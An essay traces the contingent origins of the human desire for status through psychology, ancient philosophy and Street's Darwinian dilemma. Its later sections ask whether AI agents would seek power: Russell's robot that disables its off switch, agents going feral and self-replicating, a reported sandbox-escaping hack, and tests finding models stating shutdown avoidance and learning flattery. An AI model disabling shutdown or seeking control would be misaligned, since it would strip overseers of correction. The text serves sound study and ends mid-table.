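People might not admit how much they want status, because admitting it can lower their status. Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, tested this in five studies with 1,811 participants. In the first two, employed people rated three coworkers. They gave somewhat less respect and admiration to coworkers who seemed to want status more (standardised coefficients of −0.12 and −0.14). In the second study, the penalty was larger for women (−0.25) than for men (−0.09).

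Such ratings can't show what causes what, since people who want status may also behave badly, so Choi and Anderson ran experiments. In one, 606 people read about a hardworking, pleasant colleague. Some read that the colleague wanted status, some that the colleague wanted achievement, and the rest read nothing about motives. Readers gave the colleague less status when the motive was status, although the work was the same. This seemed to be mainly because they thought a person who wanted status was more selfish. An earlier study found that people who seemed to want status got more of it, but its measure also included wanting others' approval, which may be a more likeable trait.

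Choi and Anderson cite research by Kim and Pettit, who found that people take a negative view of the desire for status and try to hide their own. The 42-country survey may therefore understate how strong the desire is. If everyone had understated it by a full point on the seven-point scale, the true average would be about 5.6, level with caring for family, and only about 8 per cent of people would be below the midpoint instead of 30 per cent. Nobody knows whether the understatement is that large. It could also differ between groups. Women, for example, may have more reason than men to sound unambitious, and so may people in a country where ambition is frowned upon.

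However, people have most reason to hide the desire from those whose respect they want. They have much less reason to hide it when answering a stranger's online questionnaire, unless they have also come to hide it from themselves. Similarly, a participant who said an ideal life would take $10 million had little to gain by pretending not to want the $100 billion.

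## What contingency implies for other human values

A man who realises that he wants a big house because he grew up in a street of big houses may feel a little foolish, and may decide that the desire isn't worth having or that he can now get rid of it. But he probably also learned to keep his promises in that street, and he doesn't feel foolish about that. If greed is suspect because of where it came from, it isn't obvious why honesty should be any less suspect.

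### Whether a contingent desire is worth having

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, seems to judge desires by their origin. In a letter preserved in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (trans. R. D. Hicks, 1925), he divides desires into natural and groundless ones, and says some natural desires are necessary for happiness, bodily comfort or life itself. In *Principal Doctrines, 29*, he blames "groundless opinion" for desires that are neither natural nor necessary. An ancient note on this passage classes a thirsty man's desire for a drink as natural and necessary, a desire for expensive food as natural but unnecessary, and a desire for crowns and statues in one's honour as neither.

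Epicurus's actual reasons, however, concern what a desire does to a person's life. In *Vatican Sayings*, a collection of maxims, he recommends asking of each desire what will happen if it is satisfied and what will happen if it isn't. Unlike going without water, which is fatal, going without a statue in one's honour leaves life much as it was. *The Principal Doctrines of Epicureanism* adds that the wealth people need by nature is limited and easy to get, while the wealth they imagine they need has no limit. Epicurus also thought that hardly anyone gets rich without serving crowds or kings. He didn't object to unsought praise, or to wealth that came by luck, which one could share with the neighbours.

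Two more of Epicurus's sayings suggest that a desire's origin isn't decisive for him. He tells his followers to reject even bodily desires if they are harmful, although these are presumably natural. He also says that friendship is desirable for itself although it began from need, which is much the same history that Mill gives the love of money.

The evidence suggests that humans are born caring how others regard them. If so, Epicurus was probably wrong to trace the desire for honour to opinion alone. His advice to give up that desire could still be good, because an inborn desire can be as hard to satisfy as a learned one. Whether it is good depends on how much harm the desire does, and psychologists have found only modest links between wanting wealth or fame and being unhappy.

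The Stoics called wealth and fame indifferent, meaning neither good nor bad. Diogenes Laertius reports two of their arguments. The first is that a good must always benefit and never harm, just as heat always warms and never cools, but wealth harms people as much as it benefits them. The second is that people can use wealth badly, and nobody can use a real good badly. The Stoics still thought wealth was worth preferring, unlike having an even number of hairs on one's head, so a Stoic would take it if he could do so without harming his character. They held that avarice is the mistaken belief that money is a good.

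The Stoics' case can't rest on where a desire comes from either, because they also counted life and health as indifferent, and few desires are more natural than the desire to stay alive. They held that we should live in agreement with nature, but Diogenes Laertius explains that this meant different things for different creatures. Other animals live naturally by following their impulses, whereas humans do so by using reason to shape theirs. An inborn craving for rank would therefore have no more authority than a learned one.

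One Stoic, Posidonius, disagreed and counted wealth and health as goods. The argument from misuse seems too strict. A good memory helps a swindler keep his lies consistent, but most people would still call it a good thing.

The origin of a desire can be a reason to reconsider it. A woman who went hungry in a war may keep her cellar full of tins for fifty years. She would feel that she needed them whether or not food was scarce, so the feeling is a poor guide to whether she needs them. Her history doesn't show, however, that she is wrong to keep them.

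### Whether a contingent desire can be changed

Knowing that a trait could have been different doesn't tell us whether anyone can change it now. A person's first language, for example, is highly contingent. A girl who grows up in Lyon speaks French, but she would have spoken Korean if a family in Seoul had adopted her at birth. Yet if she moves to Seoul at forty, she may still have a French accent after twenty years of study. Short-sightedness, by contrast, is partly inherited, but glasses correct it at once.

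The Stoics seem to have noticed that understanding a desire doesn't always remove it. They thought that the love of fame involves a mistaken belief, but they also compared it to gout, which doesn't go away when the patient learns what caused it. Mill observed that a habit, such as a harmful indulgence, can persist against a person's deliberate preference. Epicurus said that the first step is to watch over one's youth, so he may have thought such desires easier to prevent than to cure.

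A person can also reject a desire without losing it. A lecturer who has decided that academic titles are silly may still feel envious when a colleague becomes a professor. She can choose not to apply for the next title herself, but she may be unable to stop wanting it.

A family or a society can sometimes change what an individual can't. The Frenchwoman's children would speak perfect Korean if they grew up in Seoul. Parents who can't stop comparing themselves with their neighbours might bring up children who do it less, but only if upbringing affects the desire for status enough.

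### Mill and Darwin on the origin of virtue

Mill explained the love of virtue by the same process of association as the love of money. He thought nobody has an original desire for virtue, and people first want it because it brings pleasure and especially because it protects them from pain. For example, a boy may at first tell the truth because lying gets him into trouble, but later mind lying even when nobody could find out.

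Mill still wrote that the love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to others, while nothing makes him such a blessing to them as the love of virtue for its own sake. He would therefore encourage the love of virtue as much as possible, and tolerate the other desires only until they do more harm than good. He also denied that wanting something out of habit is any reason to think it good in itself. He wanted virtue to become a habit because feelings come and go, and people need to be able to rely on one another.

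This is a sensible way to tell honesty from greed, but it assumes that other people's happiness matters. A sceptic can ask where our concern for their happiness came from.

Charles Darwin thought that much of human kindness was inherited. In a letter from about April 1871, quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, his son William found it extraordinary that John Stuart Mill accepted that animals have natural social instincts but attributed human ones mostly to intellect and association. The politician and writer John Morley told Darwin that he and Mill differed less than it seemed, because Mill admitted that a moral faculty could arise by itself to a small degree. Whether kindness is contingent mainly on upbringing or on evolution depends on which of the two was right.

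Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours. Hunger is strong for a short time and hard to recall afterwards, but the social instincts are always present. An animal that remembers deserting a companion for a meal will therefore feel dissatisfied once it is no longer hungry. Language then lets the community tell each member how to behave, and habit strengthens the tendency to comply.

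Darwin did not expect every such animal to have the same conscience. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would aspire to a milder solution. Darwin doubted this, since many human societies had killed baby girls. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that human virtue would not survive if people generally accepted his theory. Darwin hoped that few people's belief in virtue had such a weak basis.

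In his reply, Sidgwick assumes that the superior bee could judge its instincts by a standard that didn't come from them. Intelligent creatures with very different histories might come to agree if they could do this. Otherwise, the bee might just use its greater intelligence to kill its brothers more efficiently.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street developed this worry into an argument against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes, even those held after reflection. She starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. It did so indirectly, by giving our ancestors simple tendencies, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, which later shaped the judgements that people put into words.

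Sharon Street suggests in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" that if we had evolved more like lions, men would often feel that a situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers wouldn't hold it against them. She also uses natural selection to explain judgements we do make, such as that we should help our own children before strangers, return favours and admire altruism. The same kind of explanation would cover a desire for rank.

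A realist has to explain how selection is related to the independent truths about value, and Street thinks that both possible answers fail:

1. If there is no relation, selection has pushed our values around as wind and tides push a boat that is meant to reach Bermuda. We could have arrived at the truth only by luck, so most of our value judgements are probably wrong.
2. If there is a relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could perceive truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account and considers it bad science. Ancestors who felt that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants. It explains nothing further to add that the feeling was correct.

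Sharon Street argues against the tracking account, which holds that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp independent truths about value. She compares these truths with truths about fire. Noticing a fire helps an animal because the fire could burn it. An independent truth that parents ought to feed their children has no comparable physical effect, so it is unclear why noticing it would help. The tracking account also has trouble with the common human tendency to treat outsiders worse, which selection easily explains but which many of us now think leads to false judgements.

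Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument, because it explains why people would hold a belief whether or not the belief was true. Probability theory makes the idea exact. Let $T$ be the claim that a certain value judgement is true, and $B$ the fact that people feel sure of it. Then

$$\frac{P(T\mid B)}{P(\text{not }T\mid B)} = \frac{P(B\mid T)}{P(B\mid \text{not }T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)}.$$

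If selection would have made people equally sure either way, the first fraction on the right is 1, and their confidence adds no support to the judgement. A thermometer that has stuck at 20 degrees is similar. The room may really be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no reason to think so. (Many philosophers believe that basic moral truths could not have been false, and then it is unclear what $P(B\mid \text{not }T)$ means.)

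Our ancestors gained from believing that they deserved more than their neighbours, and also from believing that one should return favours. If this origin discredits the first belief, it also discredits the second.

Street argues that we can test a value only against other values. If natural selection distorted all of them, thousands of years of reflection may not have corrected the errors, because the values people used to find those errors were distorted too.

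Street concludes that realism about value is false, but not that nothing matters. She thinks what is valuable depends on our attitudes, for example on which of a person's judgements would survive if he tested them against one another. On such a view, the fact that we evolved to value kindness doesn't make it less valuable, and a prejudice against outsiders can still be a mistake. The drawback is that a man's greed would not be a mistake if it fitted with all his other attitudes.

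### How realists reply

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. The account is most plausible if moral facts are ordinary facts of some kind. For example, if a fair division were one that people can keep up without quarrelling, a creature that could recognise fairness would do better. Street thinks that the realist still has to explain how we know that goodness is the same thing as those facts rather than some others, and that selection has shaped our opinions about that too.

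David Enoch argued in 2010 that moral realists don't need to claim that we evolved to track moral facts. Selection made us value survival because creatures that valued it tended to survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, our judgements would have started out roughly right even though nobody had ever perceived a moral fact.

In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) reasons similarly from the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, selection led us toward roughly correct values by making us enjoy some things and dislike others. If it is false, we may be as badly mistaken as Street says, and a realist should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced.

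These replies use a value judgement to defend our value judgements. A lion that could do philosophy might defend killing cubs in the same way, by assuming that it is good to have as many descendants as possible. A realist can correctly reply that every argument has to start somewhere, but the lion could give the same reply.

The seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses another common reply to Street's argument. Selection presumably also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. If her argument works, it seems to show that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes too, which many philosophers find absurd. They think fossils are a reason to believe in evolution whatever anyone's attitudes are. This reply gives them grounds to suspect Street's argument, but it doesn't identify the faulty step.

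The badness of pain is the hardest case for Street. She argues that a sensation counts as pain only if the person who has it dislikes it, so its badness depends on an attitude. On her view, if a drug made a patient enjoy the feeling of a broken leg, the feeling itself would give him no reason to stop it. Realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit can agree that pain requires dislike and still hold that it is bad whatever anyone believes about value. The same point applies to status. Being despised hurts, and if hurt is bad, it is bad for the person who feels it, even if his concern for what others think is contingent.

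### Attempts to debunk only some values

In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolutionary explanations cast doubt on some values but not others. In their view, natural selection easily explains why we favour ourselves, our relatives and our own group. It does not easily explain the conviction that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, because acting on that conviction would hardly have helped our ancestors. They attributed this conviction to reason. If they are right, their argument undermines the love of rank but not concern for strangers.

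If the desire for status loses its support because it favours one's own, so does parental love. Few people would accept that loving their children is as suspect as wanting to outrank their neighbours. Concern for strangers may also have a less impressive origin than reason. It could have started as sympathy for companions, which people later extended to everyone else.

Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that this selective debunking is unstable. Anyone who wants to help a stranger needs some idea of what is good for her, such as being free from pain, and natural selection explains that idea as easily as it explains greed. A selective debunker has to exempt at least one evolved belief, and other people can then ask to exempt others.

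It seems better to distinguish greed from kindness without relying on their origins. If a man thinks he deserves more than his colleagues, others can check that belief, for instance by finding out whether he does more of the work. But if he simply wants more, he may have no such belief to debunk. One can still object to the harm his greed does to other people. That objection relies on values we already hold, as does every other judgement about what is worth wanting.

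### Yudkowsky on minds without our history

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that nearly all human values are contingent on our history, but he draws no sceptical conclusion from this. In his essay "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow" (2008), he asks how natural selection, which is incapable of love, could have produced creatures that love one another. He answers that affection helped our ancestors to leave descendants and now extends to much that has nothing to do with reproduction. A mind that arose in some other way would have no particular reason to be affectionate, and it would probably lack our vanity too.

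Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Value Is Fragile" (2009) argues that losing a single value could ruin a future that kept all the others. A mind that shared every human value except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and then repeat it forever.

Yudkowsky illustrates his view with a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The correct sizes are prime numbers, although the creatures have never worked out the rule. A clever machine or a human could learn which heaps they approve of without caring about heaps, and it would be odd to call our indifference a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks that when we call kindness good we are saying something true, but that only a mind somewhat like ours would be moved by it. Street would call this antirealism, because on this view creatures who care about something else aren't making a mistake.

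Some moral realists expect any sufficiently rational mind to discover that suffering is bad. Street quotes Parfit's suggestion that humans may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. If that is right, our kindness is less of an accident than Yudkowsky believes. But a mind might recognise a truth about suffering and do nothing about it, just as a skilled torturer can know how much his victim suffers without being moved to stop.

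Darwin's account is a better basis for criticism, because it specifies the conditions in which a conscience would develop. Helping behaviour has evolved independently in other species. Well-fed vampire bats, for example, share blood with hungry roost-mates, and are more likely to feed bats that have fed them. So some form of kindness may be common among intelligent creatures that live in groups. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he is mainly concerned with minds that did not evolve in groups. He also doubts that a social past guarantees values we would recognise. In his story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), loyal and intelligent aliens consider it a duty to eat most of their own children.

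Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2023 that people learn their values during their lives from fairly simple inborn rewards, rather than inheriting the values themselves. A mind that learned from experiences like ours might therefore end up with values closer to ours than Yudkowsky expects. This is plausible for the details of human values, many of which clearly depend on upbringing. But the inborn rewards matter too, since a cat and a child can grow up in the same house and only the child will come to care about fairness.

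Kindness and the desire for status also needn't occur together. Male black grouse compete fiercely for position at their display grounds and take no part in raising the chicks. Street imagines humans who evolved more like social insects and cared intensely about the whole community but hardly about themselves. So a mind with no interest in rank could be devoted to others or completely indifferent to them.

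## Whether artificial agents would acquire these goals

Artificial agents have no ancestors and never had to compete for food or mates. If humans want rank because natural selection made them want it, a machine might lack the desire however intelligent it became. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes this view in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. He thinks people who expect intelligent machines to depose their makers are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He adds that few of them imagine AI developing "along female lines", with great ability and no wish to dominate. Females compete for rank in many mammals, so this contrast is weaker than he suggests, but his main argument doesn't depend on it.

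In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. We tend to think intelligence and rank go together because intelligence helped our ancestors gain rank. LeCun and Zador point out that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, and that orangutans are clever but solitary.

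Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, and he worries about AI all the same. So the disagreement must be about something else.

### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where other researchers challenged it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is $p$, leaving the button alone is worth $1-p$ on average, and pressing it is worth 1. The best plan is to press it, however small $p$ is, even though nobody has given the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power.

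Zador replied that a real robot would have to fear retaliation. LeCun said that designers would include safeguards in the robot's objective, just as car makers include brakes. Both replies add a cost to pressing the button. Call it $k$, and let $V$ be the value of everything the robot could still achieve if it stayed on. It then does better to press the button only if

$$pV > k.$$

For a single cup of coffee, $V$ is 1. If the chance of a shutdown is 1 per cent, any penalty above 0.01 protects the human. After the delivery, $V$ falls to 0, and LeCun is right that the robot then has no reason to resist. But if the robot must bring coffee every day, and values each cup at 99 per cent of the one before, $V$ is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the safeguard has to be a hundred times as strong. LeCun said it would be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine such an open-ended objective without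 safeguards.

The designers also have to penalise the right actions. Zador said that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. LeCun also proposed changing the objective when problems appear. That works if the robot allows it, but an agent usually has a reason to keep its present goals.

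LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate others. The orangutan example isn't convincing, because an animal that finds its own fruit and lives alone has little use for subordinates, and Russell's argument doesn't imply that it would want them. A better example for LeCun would be an animal that could gain a great deal by controlling others, understood this, and still didn't try to.

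### Wanting dominance and having a use for control

The two sides were often making different claims, and both can be true. Pinker, LeCun and Zador denied that a machine would want dominance for its own sake. Russell claimed that control could help a machine achieve some other goal, and he said explicitly that the behaviour he feared doesn't require any emotion about power.

LeCun said he understood Russell's argument but thought it mattered only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives". By then they were disagreeing about how engineers would behave rather than about machines' motives. Russell mentioned that Facebook had once chosen what to show people by maximising clicks, which he considered the wrong objective in a very powerful system. LeCun thought this unremarkable, because the company had noticed the bad effects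 and changed the objective. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that a 99.9 per cent chance of getting a machine's values right would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

An artificial agent could come to pursue wealth, status or power in at least four ways, and they don't all lead to the same kind of goal.

| Route | What it would probably produce | Means or end | What could block it |
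|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Resources and control, and status where the agent needs people's trust | Means | Limited tasks, penalties for taking control, uncertainty about the goal |
| Reward training | Pursuit of money, approval or victory, depending on the reward | Either | A better reward, and corrections when it goes wrong |
| Competition between systems | Resources and dominance over rivals | End | Human control over copying |
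| Imitation of human text | Any of them, including fame | Looks like an end, but may not last | Further training and careful instructions |

### Control and resources as means

The theorems about power suggest that resources and options help with many goals, but they don't show what an agent with a particular goal will do. A machine might seek computing power, money to rent it, or power over people who could interfere. Status would matter to it mainly as a reputation for reliability, since people give more access to a system they trust. An agent that built trust to gain access could therefore look unambitious.

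The philosopher Maarten Boudry calls the argument from usefulness "weak and speculative" in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on the evolution of AI. He points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only make moves on the board, so it can't acquire a faster computer. The example shows that skill alone doesn't bring a desire for control, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent with a bank account and an internet connection.

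In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have lasting drives that belong to a self and include staying alive, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. A language model that nobody is using does nothing. This is a good objection to the idea that current systems have secret ambitions, but it doesn't refute Russell, whose robot has a narrow target and no sense of self. It does suggest that the danger depends on how long and open-ended the task is, because a system that stops after an hour has little time to benefit from power.

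Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner knows which plans are bad and stops them, the expected value is 0.6, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. At 99 per cent confidence the figures are 0.98 and 0.99, and an owner who occasionally stopped a good plan by mistake would cancel the difference. The remedy therefore works best while the machine is still very uncertain about what its owner wants.

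### Rewards for money, approval or winning

Trainers often adjust a system repeatedly so that it does more of whatever earns a reward. Rewarding a trading program for profit encourages whatever makes money, and rewarding a chatbot when users like its answers encourages whatever pleases users, which resembles the pursuit of status.

A simple model shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose users approve of 60 per cent of honest answers and 70 per cent of flattering ones, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 0.7/0.6. If a tenth of the answers flatter at first, the odds after 15 rounds are

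$$\tfrac{1}{9}\times\left(\tfrac{7}{6}\right)^{15} \approx 1.12,$$

so a little over half of them do. Russell gave a similar warning in the Facebook debate. He said that a system which learns from rewards while dealing with people will learn to manipulate them, and advised against using fixed objectives for such systems.

A system doesn't necessarily want what its trainers reward. LeCun observed that the AI systems of 2019 optimised an objective during training and afterwards carried out their tasks without regard to it. A chatbot might have learned to flatter out of habit, with no interest in whether anyone approves, or it might have learned to aim at approval, as an end or as a means to something else. These possibilities look the same as long as flattery earns approval. To tell them apart, one would have to test the chatbot on a user who plainly dislikes flattery. It would keep flattering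 him if it had only the habit, but would change its approach if it aimed at approval.

A program trained to make profits may desire wealth, or it may only have a habit of making profits. Training a program to win need not give it a desire for status either, and Deep Blue won at chess without one.

Trainers can reward an agent for honesty as well as for winning approval, and can change the reward if it encourages bad behavior. LeCun thinks this will be much easier than changing people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and schools influence people only from outside. But engineers can use this advantage only after they notice a problem, and flattery is hard to notice because the people it affects enjoy it.

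### Competition between systems

Selection could give machines the kind of final desires that Pinker says they lack. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this will happen. AI systems differ from one another, some spread more than others, and new versions inherit features from old ones. These conditions are enough for natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. Hendrycks therefore expected competition between companies and between countries to favour deceptive, power-seeking systems.

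Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to copy and which to scrap. They don't claim that this makes AI safe, since some people breed fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal machines in the same way. They also note that economic competition made aviation safer, since passengers avoid airlines that crash.

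Their conclusion changes if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. Over many generations, systems that sought resources and resisted shutdown would leave more copies, whether or not these habits served any further purpose. Systems would come to desire resources, and dominance where rivals stood in the way, as ends in themselves. Selection would favour a concern for status only under narrower conditions, for instance if the same systems met repeatedly and gave way to those with a reputation for winning.

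One objection is that a selfish system might pretend to be docile so that people would keep copying it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That seems a fair defence against Hendrycks's argument, but the selfishness could come from another source, such as a badly chosen reward, and pretending to be docile would then help it survive the breeders' attempts to remove it.

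*Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what to select, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry quotes their objection that anyone can copy and modify openly released models, and that websites may select for engagement even if the original company selected for docility. He replies that this is still breeding, done by many breeders with different tastes, and that if a company makes its chatbot addictive, the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit, as it does with cigarettes.

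Boudry is right that the selection of AI systems isn't blind, but breeders can also produce traits they never wanted. Boudry and Friederich mention potato breeders who accidentally produced poisonous plants. Suppose customers prefer assistants that sound confident, and such assistants also tend to recommend themselves for every job. Companies that copied the most popular assistant would then spread self-promotion without intending to.

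### Imitating people

Language models learn from text written by people who wanted promotions, money and recognition. That text expresses the desire for status as well as kindness, so a model that learns to continue it could learn to speak and act like an ambitious person. This is the only one of the four routes that would easily produce a desire for fame, because fame isn't much use to most machines.

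Boudry thinks that apparent scheming by language models mostly reflects their ability to continue stories. He cites Séb Krier of Google, who points out that a model given a scenario about a rogue AI will write text to match, just as it will write declarations of undying love in a romance. On this account, the model has no final desire for power, because the ambition belongs to a character and lasts only as long as the story.

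He also argues that a language model can't really deceive anyone for its own benefit, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works. This standard seems too strict. A childless man of eighty can lie to get a bigger share of an inheritance, even though he will have no descendants to benefit. Evolution explains why the man has selfish goals, but other processes might produce them too.

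The difference between a desire and an imitation of one may not matter much in practice. A model that plays a ruthless banker can move real money if it has access to a company's accounts. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception alone can be worrying. But an imitation should be easier to interrupt than an evolved drive, since a new instruction may replace the banker with a cautious clerk. Companies can also train a model to keep to one helpful character. How well this works depends on whether the model stays in character in unusual situations, and training that rewards results could strengthen ambition that the model first acquired through imitation.

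### Where the disputants stand in 2026

LeCun is as confident as he was in 2019. He told Emily Forlini of Fortune that recent incidents didn't worry him (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). In July 2026, agents run by the AI company OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

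If he is right about the agents, the incident isn't evidence of a desire for dominance. But it fits Russell's argument rather well, because Russell's robot also does only what people asked. In 2019 LeCun based his reassurance largely on expecting that people wouldn't build powerful systems without proper safeguards, but his own description of the sandboxes suggests that they sometimes do.

LeCun also doubts that the current technology could become dangerous enough to matter. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026), he told an audience in Paris in September that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. That claim about their capabilities has no bearing on what a more capable system would want. Bengio seems to have become more worried. In 2019 he thought it reasonable to expect people to learn to give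 machines the right values, but Forlini now counts him among those deeply concerned about AI's risks.

Boudry still sees no sign that AI systems are evolving selfishness, but he thinks some will probably go feral one day, by accident or through malice. He expects docile AI systems to hunt the feral ones in a long contest like that between antivirus software and computer viruses. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are much more alarmed. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, which could open the way to uncontrolled evolution. They also argue that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare disasters. For example, if a system fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks will miss the fault about nine times in ten. At a million tasks a day, it would fail badly about ten times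 a day.

Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators have no agreed way to measure that distance. They propose checking whether the whole system around a model, not just the model, has what it needs to evolve.

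## What tests of language models show

Researchers have looked for a desire for wealth, status or power in language models by asking a model what it wants, offering it a choice, and watching what it does over days or weeks. These methods may give different results. For example, a chatbot may deny any interest in money but pick the better-paid of two jobs, or pick that job but never do anything to collect the pay.

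### What models say they want

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published an early and influential set of tests. They used a language model to write thousands of questions, some about gaining wealth or power, and asked them of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and to keep their current goals. Further training on human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, strengthened the models' stated wish to avoid being shut down.

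These models had no money and no way to get any, and their ambitious answers may just have been imitations of human text. Perez and colleagues also found that larger models tended to repeat the opinions of whoever seemed to be asking, so a model's answer can depend on what the question suggests about the questioner.

Later chatbots have given much more modest answers. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a questionnaire that measures how much people care about various values, including power, which he defines as status and control over people and resources. In 2024 Dorit Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave it to four chatbots (Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and compared the answers with those of people in 49 countries. The chatbots put less weight on power and achievement than people did, and more on everyone's welfare. A company would want its chatbot to sound roughly like this, so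 the answers may reflect the training more than any desires.

Instructions can change these answers considerably. Naama Rozen and colleagues found that when they gave models a questionnaire about values without such instructions, the answers did not fit together as human answers do. People who prize power, for example, usually care less about equality. When the researchers told a model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, its answers followed the human pattern much more closely. The same model can therefore answer convincingly as someone who loves power or as someone who renounces it, depending on the instruction.

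Yuanpu Cao and colleagues could also make Llama 2 and Mistral models express more or less desire for wealth and power without changing the instructions, by altering the models' internal activity as they answered. This doesn't show that the models had no desires to begin with, since an ambitious actor can also play a monk. But an actor has a life outside the role, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a language model. The best candidate is how it answers with no special instructions, and companies choose that default through training.

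*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, looked for something more stable than single answers. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$ that best fitted the answers. In their model, the chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

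where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $x$ is 1 unit better than $y$ and each variance is 1/2, a model should prefer $x$ about 84 per cent of the time. The choices of larger models fitted this formula better, which means that they came closer to a single consistent ranking of outcomes.

A model's preferences can be consistent without wealth or power ranking near the top. For example, a model that always answered as a contented monk would fit the formula very well. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. So even if a model has stable preferences, its developers can replace them.

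### A promised thousand dollars

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' reported motivation matches their choices. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all much weaker than the best models of 2026. The models rated their motivation for 1,305 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. They tended to give low ratings to tedious jobs, such as counting to a billion, and high ratings to explaining computer code. Their ratings were similar when they were asked again in a new session, with an average correlation of 0.88.

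In separate sessions, the models had to choose between two tasks. On average, their stated motivation was about 12 points higher for the task they chose than for the one they rejected. The strength of this link varied widely between models. For GPT-4o, an extra 10 points of stated motivation roughly tripled the odds of choosing a task, while for Llama 3.1 it raised them by only about a fifth.

Nahum and colleagues then added a sentence to one of the two tasks. The sentence promised a $1,000 reward for success, threatened punishment, or said the task was probably too hard and there was no point in trying. Without this sentence, a model would pick that task half the time.

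| Model | Picked with a promise of $1,000 | Picked with a threat of punishment | Picked when told there was no point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 43.2% | 24.7% |
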